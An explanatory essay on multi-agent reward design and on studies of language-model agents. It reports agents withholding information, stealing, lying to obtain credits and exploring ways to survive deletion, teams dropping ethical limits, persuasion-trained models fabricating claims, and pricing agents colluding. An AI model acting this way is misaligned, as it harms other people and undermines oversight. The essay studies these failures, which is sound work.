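Researchers who train teams on a shared reward often find that some members learn to do almost nothing, which they call the lazy agent problem. It looks like free-riding but has a different cause. In the pot game, an agent rewarded with its own payoff rests because resting is its best choice. If it is rewarded with the society's total instead, resting lowers its reward by 2, so it rests only if it hasn't learned this.

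Suppose an agent with a perfectly aligned reward tries working ten times and resting ten times while the others act at random, then keeps whichever earned more on average. With four agents, it mistakenly picks resting less than 1% of the time. With a hundred, it does so about a third of the time.

Skill differences can produce the same result without any randomness. If one robot in a kitchen already cooks well, a second robot's clumsy first attempts to help will get in the first robot's way. The shared reward falls whenever the second robot moves, so it learns to stand still. Even a difference reward would at first be negative, because the second robot really is making things worse. It needs practice that doesn't count against the team, or a reward for improving.

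### The price of a difference reward

The designer has to compute what would have happened without the agent. In the pot game this takes one subtraction, because the designer knows the rule. In the fishing village, removing one agent's 20-ton catch in March means recalculating the fish stock for every month that follows. The other four agents would also have seen a fuller lake and might have caught more, so the designer has to rerun the simulation to capture their responses.

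Calculating difference rewards for the six agents on Kumar and colleagues' grid would take six extra simulations for each actual run, each leaving out one agent. Attacks and thefts there succeed by chance, so a rerun can also differ for reasons unrelated to the missing agent. Outside a simulator, the designer can't rerun events and has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, object that difference rewards scale poorly and require privileged information.

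The derivation above shows that any c keeps the reward aligned, so a bad estimate of the society without agent i adds noise but does not give the agent a wrong incentive, as long as the agent cannot influence the estimate. If the designer estimates "the lake without this agent" from the current stock, which the agent's own fishing has already lowered, the agent can raise its reward by lowering that estimate.

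An aligned reward also rules out only the failures that a single agent could correct. In a modified version of the game, four agents earn a prize of 12 if at least two of them work and nothing otherwise, and work still costs each worker 1. Two workers give a society score of 10. If nobody works, the score is 0, and an agent that starts working alone lowers it to −1. Everyone resting is therefore an equilibrium whether agents are rewarded with the society's total or with the difference reward. Tumer and Wolpert themselves note that a point no agent can improve alone may not be the best that several could reach by moving together.

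In this game, the difference rewards also don't add up to the society score. When exactly two agents work, losing either would lower the score from 10 to −1, so each receives 11, and the total is 22. The excess is harmless if the rewards are only numbers in a training program, but if they are money or computing time, the designer gives out more than the result is worth.

A difference reward also reproduces any flaw in the society score. If the score is total catch, the fishers would receive full reward for emptying the lake in the last month.

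### Rewards along the way

Many tasks are so long that a score at the end gives agents too little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping. Su and colleagues illustrate a familiar way it can fail with imagined warehouse robots that assemble furniture and earn points for picking up screws. The robots learn to pick up and drop the same screw repeatedly.

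Potential-based shaping prevents this kind of loop. The designer gives each state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to success. A step from state s to state s′ then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the agent's reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight that training gives to a reward one step later. If holding a screw has a potential of 1 and not holding it has a potential of 0, picking it up earns γ and dropping it costs 1. The drop comes one step later, so it counts as γ, and the loop earns exactly nothing.

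Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way. If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change that number through its behaviour, so it ranks its strategies as it did before.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the idea to games with several learning agents. Each agent can have its own potential. Shaping still shifts each agent's total reward by a constant that no agent's behaviour affects, so every best response stays a best response and the game's equilibria don't change.

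That guarantee doesn't cover which equilibrium the agents reach. In the game with the prize of 12, shaping leaves both equilibria in place, but it changes the rewards agents receive early in training and so may lead them towards working or towards resting. Shaping also can't repair a bad division of the score. An agent that loses 0.25 by working in the pot game still loses 0.25 with shaping, because any bonus for starting work has to be cancelled out by the end. Shaping can help agents learn behaviour that the existing reward already makes worthwhile, but a designer who wants different behaviour has to change the reward itself.

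### OpenAI Five

Between 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a team of five agents, called OpenAI Five, to play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training and gives an unusually complete account of how OpenAI divided the reward among the agents. In the game, two teams of five "heroes" fight over a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero. OpenAI Five learned by playing against current and older versions of itself, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

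The stated objective was to win, but the reward also included many smaller achievements. The team chose these at the start from its knowledge of the game and later changed them only slightly. Every hero received 5 points for a win and 6 for the destruction of an enemy barracks. A hero earned 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and lost 1 for dying. It also lost 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned it so much reward.

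Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero kept the reward for gaining gold even after losing it, so it could earn the same reward again by replacing the gold.

Berner and colleagues then adjusted the rewards in three ways. First, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so most of the points come late, and training would otherwise have neglected the opening. Second, they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, since only one team can win. Without this change, a hero that gathered 1,000 gold at the start would earn 6 points, more than the 5 for a win, and both teams could do well by collecting gold without fighting. The subtraction gives all ten heroes 0 if each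 gathers 1,000 gold.

The third adjustment, "team spirit", deals with the division inside the team. If ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero's final reward is

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share all their rewards. Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately cared about τ = 1, because they wanted actions that help the whole team. But they started at 0.3, because lower values make the reward less noisy while each hero learns basic fighting skills early in training. In Tumer and Wolpert's terms, they began with a more learnable reward and moved towards a more aligned one.

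Suppose a hero can take something that earns it 1 point and lowers a teammate's score by 2. The team's average falls by 0.2, so the hero's own reward changes by (1 − τ) − 0.2τ, or 1 − 1.2τ. The hero therefore gains by taking it unless τ is above about 0.83. The gain is 0.64 when τ is 0.3 and 0.04 when τ is 0.8.

OpenAI Five finished training at τ = 1. In a second run, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of the game and raised τ only to 0.8, because the agent matched OpenAI Five's skill before the planned increase to 1. Harmful trades as finely balanced as the one above evidently did not seriously hinder the new agent. Smaller tests with fixed values of τ support starting low. A value of 0 was best at the very beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. These tests covered only early training, and the claim that 1 is best later is the team's hypothesis.

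A higher shaped reward still did not always mean more wins. At one stage the five heroes tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two. The team added a penalty for leaving an assigned path, although a later test suggested that it may not have been needed. The team found another mismatch by accident, when a member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero. The new version won about 55% of its games, but its shaped reward was about the same as before. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not produced the improvement.

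Another agent, trained on wins and losses alone, learned much more slowly but consistently beat a program with hand-written rules. Shaping thus sped up learning, but the shaped reward could fail to reflect real differences in how often agents won.

### Rewards written by language models

The Dota reward depended on people who knew the game well. Su and colleagues argue that hand-made rewards for groups of agents are becoming obsolete. In their proposal, a designer states the objective in plain language and a language model writes the reward as code. The agents train on that reward, the model compares their behaviour with the stated objective, and it revises the code where the two differ. (They treat agents that coordinate by talking to each other as a separate approach.)

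Su and colleagues' best evidence comes from EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards from a simulator's source code and a task description. They report that these rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. Each task involved a single agent, so none tested how to divide a score. Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. Their position paper proposes five experiments but reports no results from them.

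Suppose the designer writes that the agents should work together for the good of the group. A model could reasonably turn this into a share of the pot, the society's total, a difference reward or a fixed bonus for working. A bonus of 2 gives the right incentive in the pot game, but where two workers are enough to win the prize of 12, it also rewards the third and fourth for work that adds nothing. The designer's instruction doesn't specify which reward to use, yet the choice determines whether anyone works and whether their work is useful. Su and colleagues acknowledge that "agents should cooperate" has many readings and that one model may produce quite different rewards under different prompts.

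In one of the paper's planned experiments, the designer announces halfway through training that "safety is now paramount", and the target becomes 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. Most people would take "paramount" to mean that safety comes before everything else, but under this formula a gain of 7 in speed makes up for a loss of 3 in safety. Translating the stated objective into numbers still leaves the same room for error.

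A language model could still make parts of the problem easier. If it reads the simulator's code, it can write the counterfactual into the reward, a step human designers often skip because it is tedious. It can also watch for crude exploits such as the dropped screw and rewrite the reward within hours instead of weeks. But a model that judges whether behaviour matches the objective is also a scorer, and training on its revisions pushes agents to satisfy its interpretation of the objective. Su and colleagues also warn that changing the reward frequently may destabilise learning.

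Su and colleagues expect prompts to save the most effort in large groups, because they predict that writing rewards by hand takes more work as the number of agents grows, while a single prompt stays the same length. The difference reward is a counterexample, since its formula is the same for four agents as for a hundred. Computing it does take more work as agents are added, and a language model doesn't remove that work. Su and colleagues accept that crediting individual agents will remain difficult. One measure they propose is the correlation between an agent's contribution and the credit it receives, and calculating it requires first working out what would have happened without that agent.

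The proposal therefore mostly moves the gap between the stated objective and the implemented reward, because a model instead of an engineer translates the objective into code. The model's translation may well be better, but fewer people may read it. Su and colleagues count readability as an advantage, and they plan to test whether 60 participants predict agents' behaviour better from about two sentences of plain language than from about 20 lines of reward code. The agents, however, train on the code. If the code rewards each agent with its own share of the pot, a participant who has read only that the agents should work together will expect all four to work, but none will.

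## Instructions and rules the reward does not enforce

Language-model agents can read instructions, so many designers write the society's goal or a list of forbidden acts into every agent's prompt and leave the payoffs unchanged. This takes far less work than computing a difference reward, but it relies entirely on the agents' willingness to follow the prompt to keep the society to its stated objective.

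### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a simulated company where ten copies of one language model work for 20 rounds. The agents start with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's sales, divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of pieces it holds and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and without penalty.

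Every prompt tells the agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. The agent's own payoff is

R_i = Σ_t r·x_{i,t},

where r is $10,000 and x_{i,t} is the number of tasks that agent i submits in round t. The instruction asks for something else, the sum over all agents:

W = Σ_j R_j.

If agent 3 sends agent 1 the last piece it needs, R_1 and W can each rise by $10,000, while R_3 stays the same. The designer tells agents to maximise one quantity while their payoff depends on another, which Yadav and colleagues call the instruction-utility gap. The gap is milder than free-riding in the pot game, where an agent lost 0.25 by working, because here a selfish agent loses nothing by sending a piece.

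For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. It needs one round to ask and another to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 tasks in ten of these two-round cycles. The program averaged 204, because information spreads and some later tasks need no requests. This figure, which Yadav and colleagues treat as the ceiling, is a ceiling only for agents that wait for requests. The rules also allow agents to send all their pieces to everyone in the first round. If every agent did so, each could finish two tasks in every later round, or about 380 in all.

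Over five runs per model, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 79% of the 204 tasks and o3-mini 50%, while o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, averaged only 17%. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its output, though eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. All eight date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

An agent may fail because it doesn't share, or because it doesn't ask for what it needs or submit what it has finished. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The system made all the requests in one condition and answered them all truthfully in another. The first three columns below show output as a share of the 204 tasks, and the last two show the change from normal play under two remedies.

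| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated | With a sharing bonus | With an explicit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% | +83% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% | +25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% | +99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | +47% | +78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% | +6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% | +2% |
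| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | +10% | +21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +20% | +64% |

When sharing was automatic, o3 did nearly as well as the program, so it was clearly able to ask and submit. When sharing was the only thing it had to do, it reached 15%. Its private notes also suggest that sharing was the problem. Yadav and colleagues searched them for phrases about withholding or leverage and found some in 39% of o3's notes but in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

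Bargaining could serve a selfish agent. An agent loses nothing in the current round by sending a piece, but over 20 rounds it might get something in return by holding the piece back. In practice, bargaining left everyone worse off, with an o3 agent completing about 3 tasks on average and a Gemini-2.5-Pro agent about 16.

Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category as o3, but their evidence for o3-mini is weaker. Automating the requests cut its output from 50% to 17%, although an agent willing to share should do at least as well when others ask for everything they need. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained language about withholding. With automated requests, it still answered 76% but failed to submit many tasks for which it held all four pieces. Some of the drop in output seems to come from o3-mini struggling with the number of messages.

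### A bonus and a protocol

The first remedy was a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece an agent truthfully sent. The second was a protocol that left payoffs unchanged and gave agents three instructions: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can.

Yadav and colleagues recommend the bonus for models that won't share and the protocol for models that struggle to carry out the work. That fits o3, which went from 34 tasks to 100 with the bonus and to 63 with the protocol. But the protocol did more than the bonus for each of the other seven models, although both effects were close to zero for the strongest. GPT-5-mini, which was also supposedly unwilling to share, nearly doubled its output from 79 tasks to 157 with the protocol alone. For most of these models, then, a vague instruction seems to have been a bigger problem than a missing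 incentive, since "Maximise total revenue" doesn't specify that an agent should answer a colleague before looking for its own missing piece.

Nobody trained the models on the bonus either, so it could affect them only through what they read about it. The experiment measures how agents respond to a description of an incentive. Training on the same incentive might have a different effect.

The bonus also creates a new gap between objective and reward, because it rewards agents for sending information rather than finishing tasks. With the bonus, Gemini-2.5-Pro sent 26% more pieces of information than other agents requested, up from about 8% without it. This did no harm, since the environment ignored repeat transfers and extra information is useful in this game. In a company where reading messages takes time, or where some information is confidential, the same bonus would reward agents for sending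 too many messages or leaking confidential information.

A third change suggests that the agents may have misjudged what counted as success. Each prompt normally includes a "Revenue Board" that lists every agent's individual earnings without ranking them. Yadav and colleagues removed it, along with public system messages and the agents' records of their own past notes. Output rose by 22% to 49% for o3, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Seeing a list of individual earnings may lead an agent to believe that its own earnings are the score, whatever the instruction says. But three things were removed at once, so the results can't show that the board was responsible.

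### What crime paid in Emergence World

Sharing in the simulated company simply went unrewarded, but in Emergence World, a simulated town, some forbidden acts brought their own rewards. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five such towns, each with ten agents and run for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed all four models. Every town had the same roles, starting resources and set of more than 120 tools. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes the operator, Emergence AI, as an enterprise AI startup. Emergence AI therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, though it has released its prompts and logs for others to check.

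Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, reports that the town as a whole had no goal. Each agent had a role with a personal aim, and each had to stay alive. Energy fell constantly, and an agent died when it ran out. To recharge, an agent had to go home and spend "compute credits", of which it started with three. Every few days the agents presented their achievements and voted on which of their peers deserved more credits. Agents could also receive credits as gifts or steal them.

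| Forbidden act | What the agent could gain | What the act did to others |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | All the victim's credits, up to ten | Took the means to buy energy |
| Punching | "Influence", one of the agent's four needs | Damaged the victim |
| Arson | No listed gain | Closed a building for four hours |

Theft paid in the currency of survival, and a single theft could bring in more than three times an agent's starting credits. The theft tool even sent the thief home automatically, to the one place where it could turn credits into energy. The main cost was social, because the victim and anyone nearby learned who had done it, and these same agents voted on grants and could vote to remove a resident. How much that mattered depended on the other agents. (Pricing each forbidden act in this way is a useful audit test.)

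Agents could regain influence by punching, writing a good blog post, or getting a proposal accepted. The designers foresaw that agents might write worthless blog posts to raise their influence, so they added a reviewer that rejected poor ones. Punches needed no approval. The prompt only said that violence was criminal, and the same passage listed physical dominance as a source of influence.

The written prohibitions were also weaker than the study's summary suggests. Akkil and colleagues write that the agents received them through the town's constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions. But the constitution's five founding articles, which they reprint, don't mention theft, violence or arson. The prompt calls theft illegal and "not recommended". Only a tool description addresses arson, and it reserves the act for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent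 could read as permission.

Some roles also conflicted with the agents' other instructions. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" had instructions to "take what you can". An agent that punched or stole may have been following one instruction while breaking another.

### Five towns with the same payoffs

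Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, though they don't give the exact number, and report one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was consistent but the numbers varied. The crime counts below come from the company's account and cover successful punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
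| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

(For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent gives 237 crimes, and neither account explains the difference.)

Grok's and Gemini's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total was higher because Grok's agents died sooner. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes because they did very little of anything, including the work that would have kept them alive. Scoring the towns only by number of crimes would rank theirs second, even though they died.

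Crime was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, since Claude's agents all lived without it and Grok's all died despite it. Agents also did not mainly choose the crime with the highest payoff. In the mixed town, the only one for which Akkil and colleagues publish counts by type, the 237 offences were 158 acts of violence or intimidation, 55 arsons and 24 thefts. Theft was the only offence that directly helped an agent stay alive, yet it made up a tenth of the total, while arson, which had no listed payoff, made up nearly a quarter. Thefts may have been limited because agents can steal only where there are credits to take, but payoffs alone would not explain so much arson.

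The payoffs fit another behaviour better, which is lying about having no credits. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception and then checked the flags against the record of how many credits each agent held. In Claude's town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent told another that it had no credits and would shut down, while it still had some. This was more than in any other town. A successful plea earns credits, as theft does, without the risk of a punishable act. The study describes its rules as banning deception, but the prohibitions it lists as placed in the prompt cover only violence and theft. The count of 18 overstates the number of separate incidents, because a claim sent to five agents counts five times. Together with 11 flags from experiments that the agents had openly declared, the 18 cases amount to about six episodes.

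In September 2026, Emergence AI released a sequel with seven towns that ran for 16 days. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. Barkley also reports that the agents developed a language that observers found hard to follow. The sequel adds evidence that false information can lead agents to use a legitimate vote against another agent, but the shocks don't test whether making theft less profitable would reduce it.

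### Teams that drop a constraint

A rule can also exist only in a model's training. Anthropic publishes a specification of how its Claude models should behave and trains them to follow it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, tested in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* whether models that follow this specification when working alone still follow it in a team. The teams did not compete and had one shared goal, so their members, unlike the residents of Emergence World, had nothing to gain at each other's expense.

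In ten of the study's 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy answered a client's request for a proposal. Each request drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so a profitable but harmful answer was available. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coders wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a set in which false articles attracted more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

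For comparison, a single agent running on the same model did each task. In the consultancy tasks, it also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. A language model graded the proposals on business value and on a set of principles adapted from Anthropic's specification. The researchers scored the software by running it and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases. They scaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1. None of these scores served as a reward during the task.

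With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than a single agent in both settings. The figures below are the team's average score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

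In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, called the idea predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team of agents proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and planned to limit regulators' attention. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

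A refusal earns a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often than teams, so refusals could have accounted for most of the gap in ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the single agent's advantage fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original scale of 1 to 7, which is still more than three quarters of the original gap. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. These raters also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams. The automated grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics, and they agreed only moderately with the grader on individual proposals.

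Transcripts suggest that the constraint got lost partly because a manager divided the work and agents tended to overlook whatever it left out of their subtasks. An agent assigned only to project revenue did so without asking where the revenue came from. Agents with broader roles did raise objections, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that compiled the proposal heard mostly from those who had cooperated.

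Review by other agents didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and sent it to a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

This is another form of the instruction-utility gap. Every member received the team's goal in its assignment but the restriction only through training, and because the work was divided, most members had no occasion to apply the restriction. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures. The structure made little difference, and the share of agents told in their prompts to ignore ethics mattered more.

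The gap doesn't appear in every model. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams were less effective than its single agents because members often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that a model can follow its specification when working alone and depart from it in a team, which their results support.

### Reward or disposition

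Critics can reply that these experiments reveal the models' dispositions and have little to do with rewards. The five towns had identical payoffs, yet crime ranged from none to 683 cases. In the simulated company, one model reached 17% of the benchmark and another reached 79% under the same formula for R_i. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, even though the tasks stayed the same.

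The reply is right about Emergence World. Akkil and colleagues varied the model and held the payoffs fixed, so their design can show only what the model contributes. Measuring the effect of the reward would take another experiment, with the same model in two towns that differ only in whether theft yields credits. Yadav and colleagues come closest to this when they add the bonus, and o3's output nearly triples. So what agents read about their payoffs can matter a great deal, at least for some models.

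A model's disposition is not fixed either. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraint of the surrounding agents. A simpler possibility is that fights need two willing sides, since much of the violence in Grok's town was retaliation.

The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ran on the same model and had the same payoffs, but their rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The conflict mediator, whose role had called for physical confrontations, had the lowest rate. One Claude agent committed no offences in Claude's town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down its home twice, and the Claude agent then threatened the Gemini agent once and stole from it twice. Opus 4.1 also behaved differently alone than in a team, although its training was the same.

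The reply makes the problem more pressing for a designer. If the payoffs don't enforce a rule, compliance depends on the models' dispositions, which can change when someone replaces the model with a cheaper one, adds agents from another company or splits the work differently. Those dispositions also come from training, much of it on rewards, and further training can change them. All the agents in these studies had fixed weights. If a developer trained the town's residents to survive, every theft that paid for a recharge would make theft more likely, and the sentence calling it illegal would not affect the reward. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, selection alone turned a population towards short wrong answers, although no agent knew how it was paid.

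Akkil and colleagues recommend that designers make forbidden actions impossible to carry out rather than rely on the text. Their program already does this for some actions. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall. For theft, the program checked only that the victim was close enough. A stricter check could have blocked every theft in the five towns. It would not have blocked false pleas for credits, because agents made them in ordinary speech, and a program that can't distinguish true pleas from false ones would have to forbid both.

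## When competing agents each maximise their own reward

Blocking forbidden actions doesn't prevent harm from permitted ones. Sellers in a market, for example, are allowed to set their own prices and describe their products attractively. If each seller's agent maximises that seller's profit, every reward can be implemented correctly even though none includes the market's stated objective of good products at fair prices.

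### Rewards for beating a rival

With only two agents in the pot game, a worker gives up 1 and gets back 1.5, so rewarding each agent with its own payoff is enough to make both work. If the designer instead rewards each agent with its lead over the other, working reduces an agent's reward by 1, because the pot adds the same amount to both payoffs. Both agents therefore rest and get a payoff of 0, when each would have got 2 if both had worked.

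A relative reward can also give an agent a reason to harm its rival. An agent that gives up 0.5 of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by 1 increases its lead by 0.5. The two agents' leads always add up to zero, so their total reward is the same however well or badly the society does. This suits a contest like Dota 2, where the stated objective was to win. But market share, votes, a place in a news feed and survival when the Overseer removes agents by rank are also relative rewards, and in those cases the stated objective usually concerns more than who comes first.

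### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. (The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, by way of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on races to the bottom, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains.)

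For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message the majority chose and the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other message. A second version, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but the training signal depended only on which message won.

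El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new cases per task, and GPT-4o flag harmful messages. The results below are for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the comparisons.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
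| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | +5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | +3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | +4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | +7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | +2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

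In one pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the second from Llama trained with it. The 14.0% amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate. For elections, the abstract sets Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's rise in disinformation. The best-known figure, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, does match its gain, and it means that Qwen went from about 17 false posts to 49. On the same task Llama went from about 80 to 57. (A reader commenting at Language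 Log complained of "spurious precision", which seems fair.)

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of biographies. The gains in win rate held up. Populism rose again, by 19% on average, and misrepresentation rose by 18%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populism is the most consistent of the harms, and the others depend on the model and the audience. For sales, at least, the gain carried over to real people, who were shown pairs of Llama's pitches and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

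The experiment also did not test the race to the bottom that its title suggests. During training, a message competed with another draft by the same model, and afterwards the trained model faced an opponent that had stopped learning. The race is an inference, though a reasonable one. If two honest sellers split 100 customers evenly, and one trains its agent this way and gets the 56% that El and Zou measured, the other is left with 44 and has a strong reason to do the same. Once both have done it, they are back at 50 each, but their pitches are somewhat less reliable, and either seller would lose customers by going back alone.

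### Persuasion without a rival

A gap between the stated objective and the implemented reward may arise even without a rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a single persuader to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It had three turns to convince a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

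Training increased how far the smaller of two main models shifted the belief of an initially sceptical juror, from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is certainty. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. A judge model could check each claim against a fixed list of evidence, so these counts are easier to trust than a general verdict of "misleading".

El and Zou showed that win rates and harms often rose together, but not that the false claims caused the wins. Wei and colleagues examined directly which tactics were associated with persuasion, using 8,800 conversations. After they allowed for the strength of each case and the prompt used, misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change its belief, and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated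 with larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could reinforce whichever kind the model found first.

Telling the models which tactics were acceptable cut misaligned tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training, but the effect faded as they trained on the unchanged reward. Sometimes a model identified a tactic as prohibited in its written reasoning and then used it in its message. This fits El and Zou's finding that models did not keep following an instruction to be truthful. It suggests that the harms they observed came mainly from a reward that ignored the truth, which competition gives each seller a reason to keep.

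### How pricing agents avoid competing

Competition is supposed to protect customers by pushing prices down. Agents that maximise profit can learn to avoid this, without agreeing to anything.

The best-known demonstration that pricing agents can learn to collude is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. Their sellers used Q-learning, an older method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After long training, the sellers charged more than the competitive price, which is the equilibrium price if they meet only once. When one seller cut its price, its rival responded with lower prices for several periods before the punishment faded.

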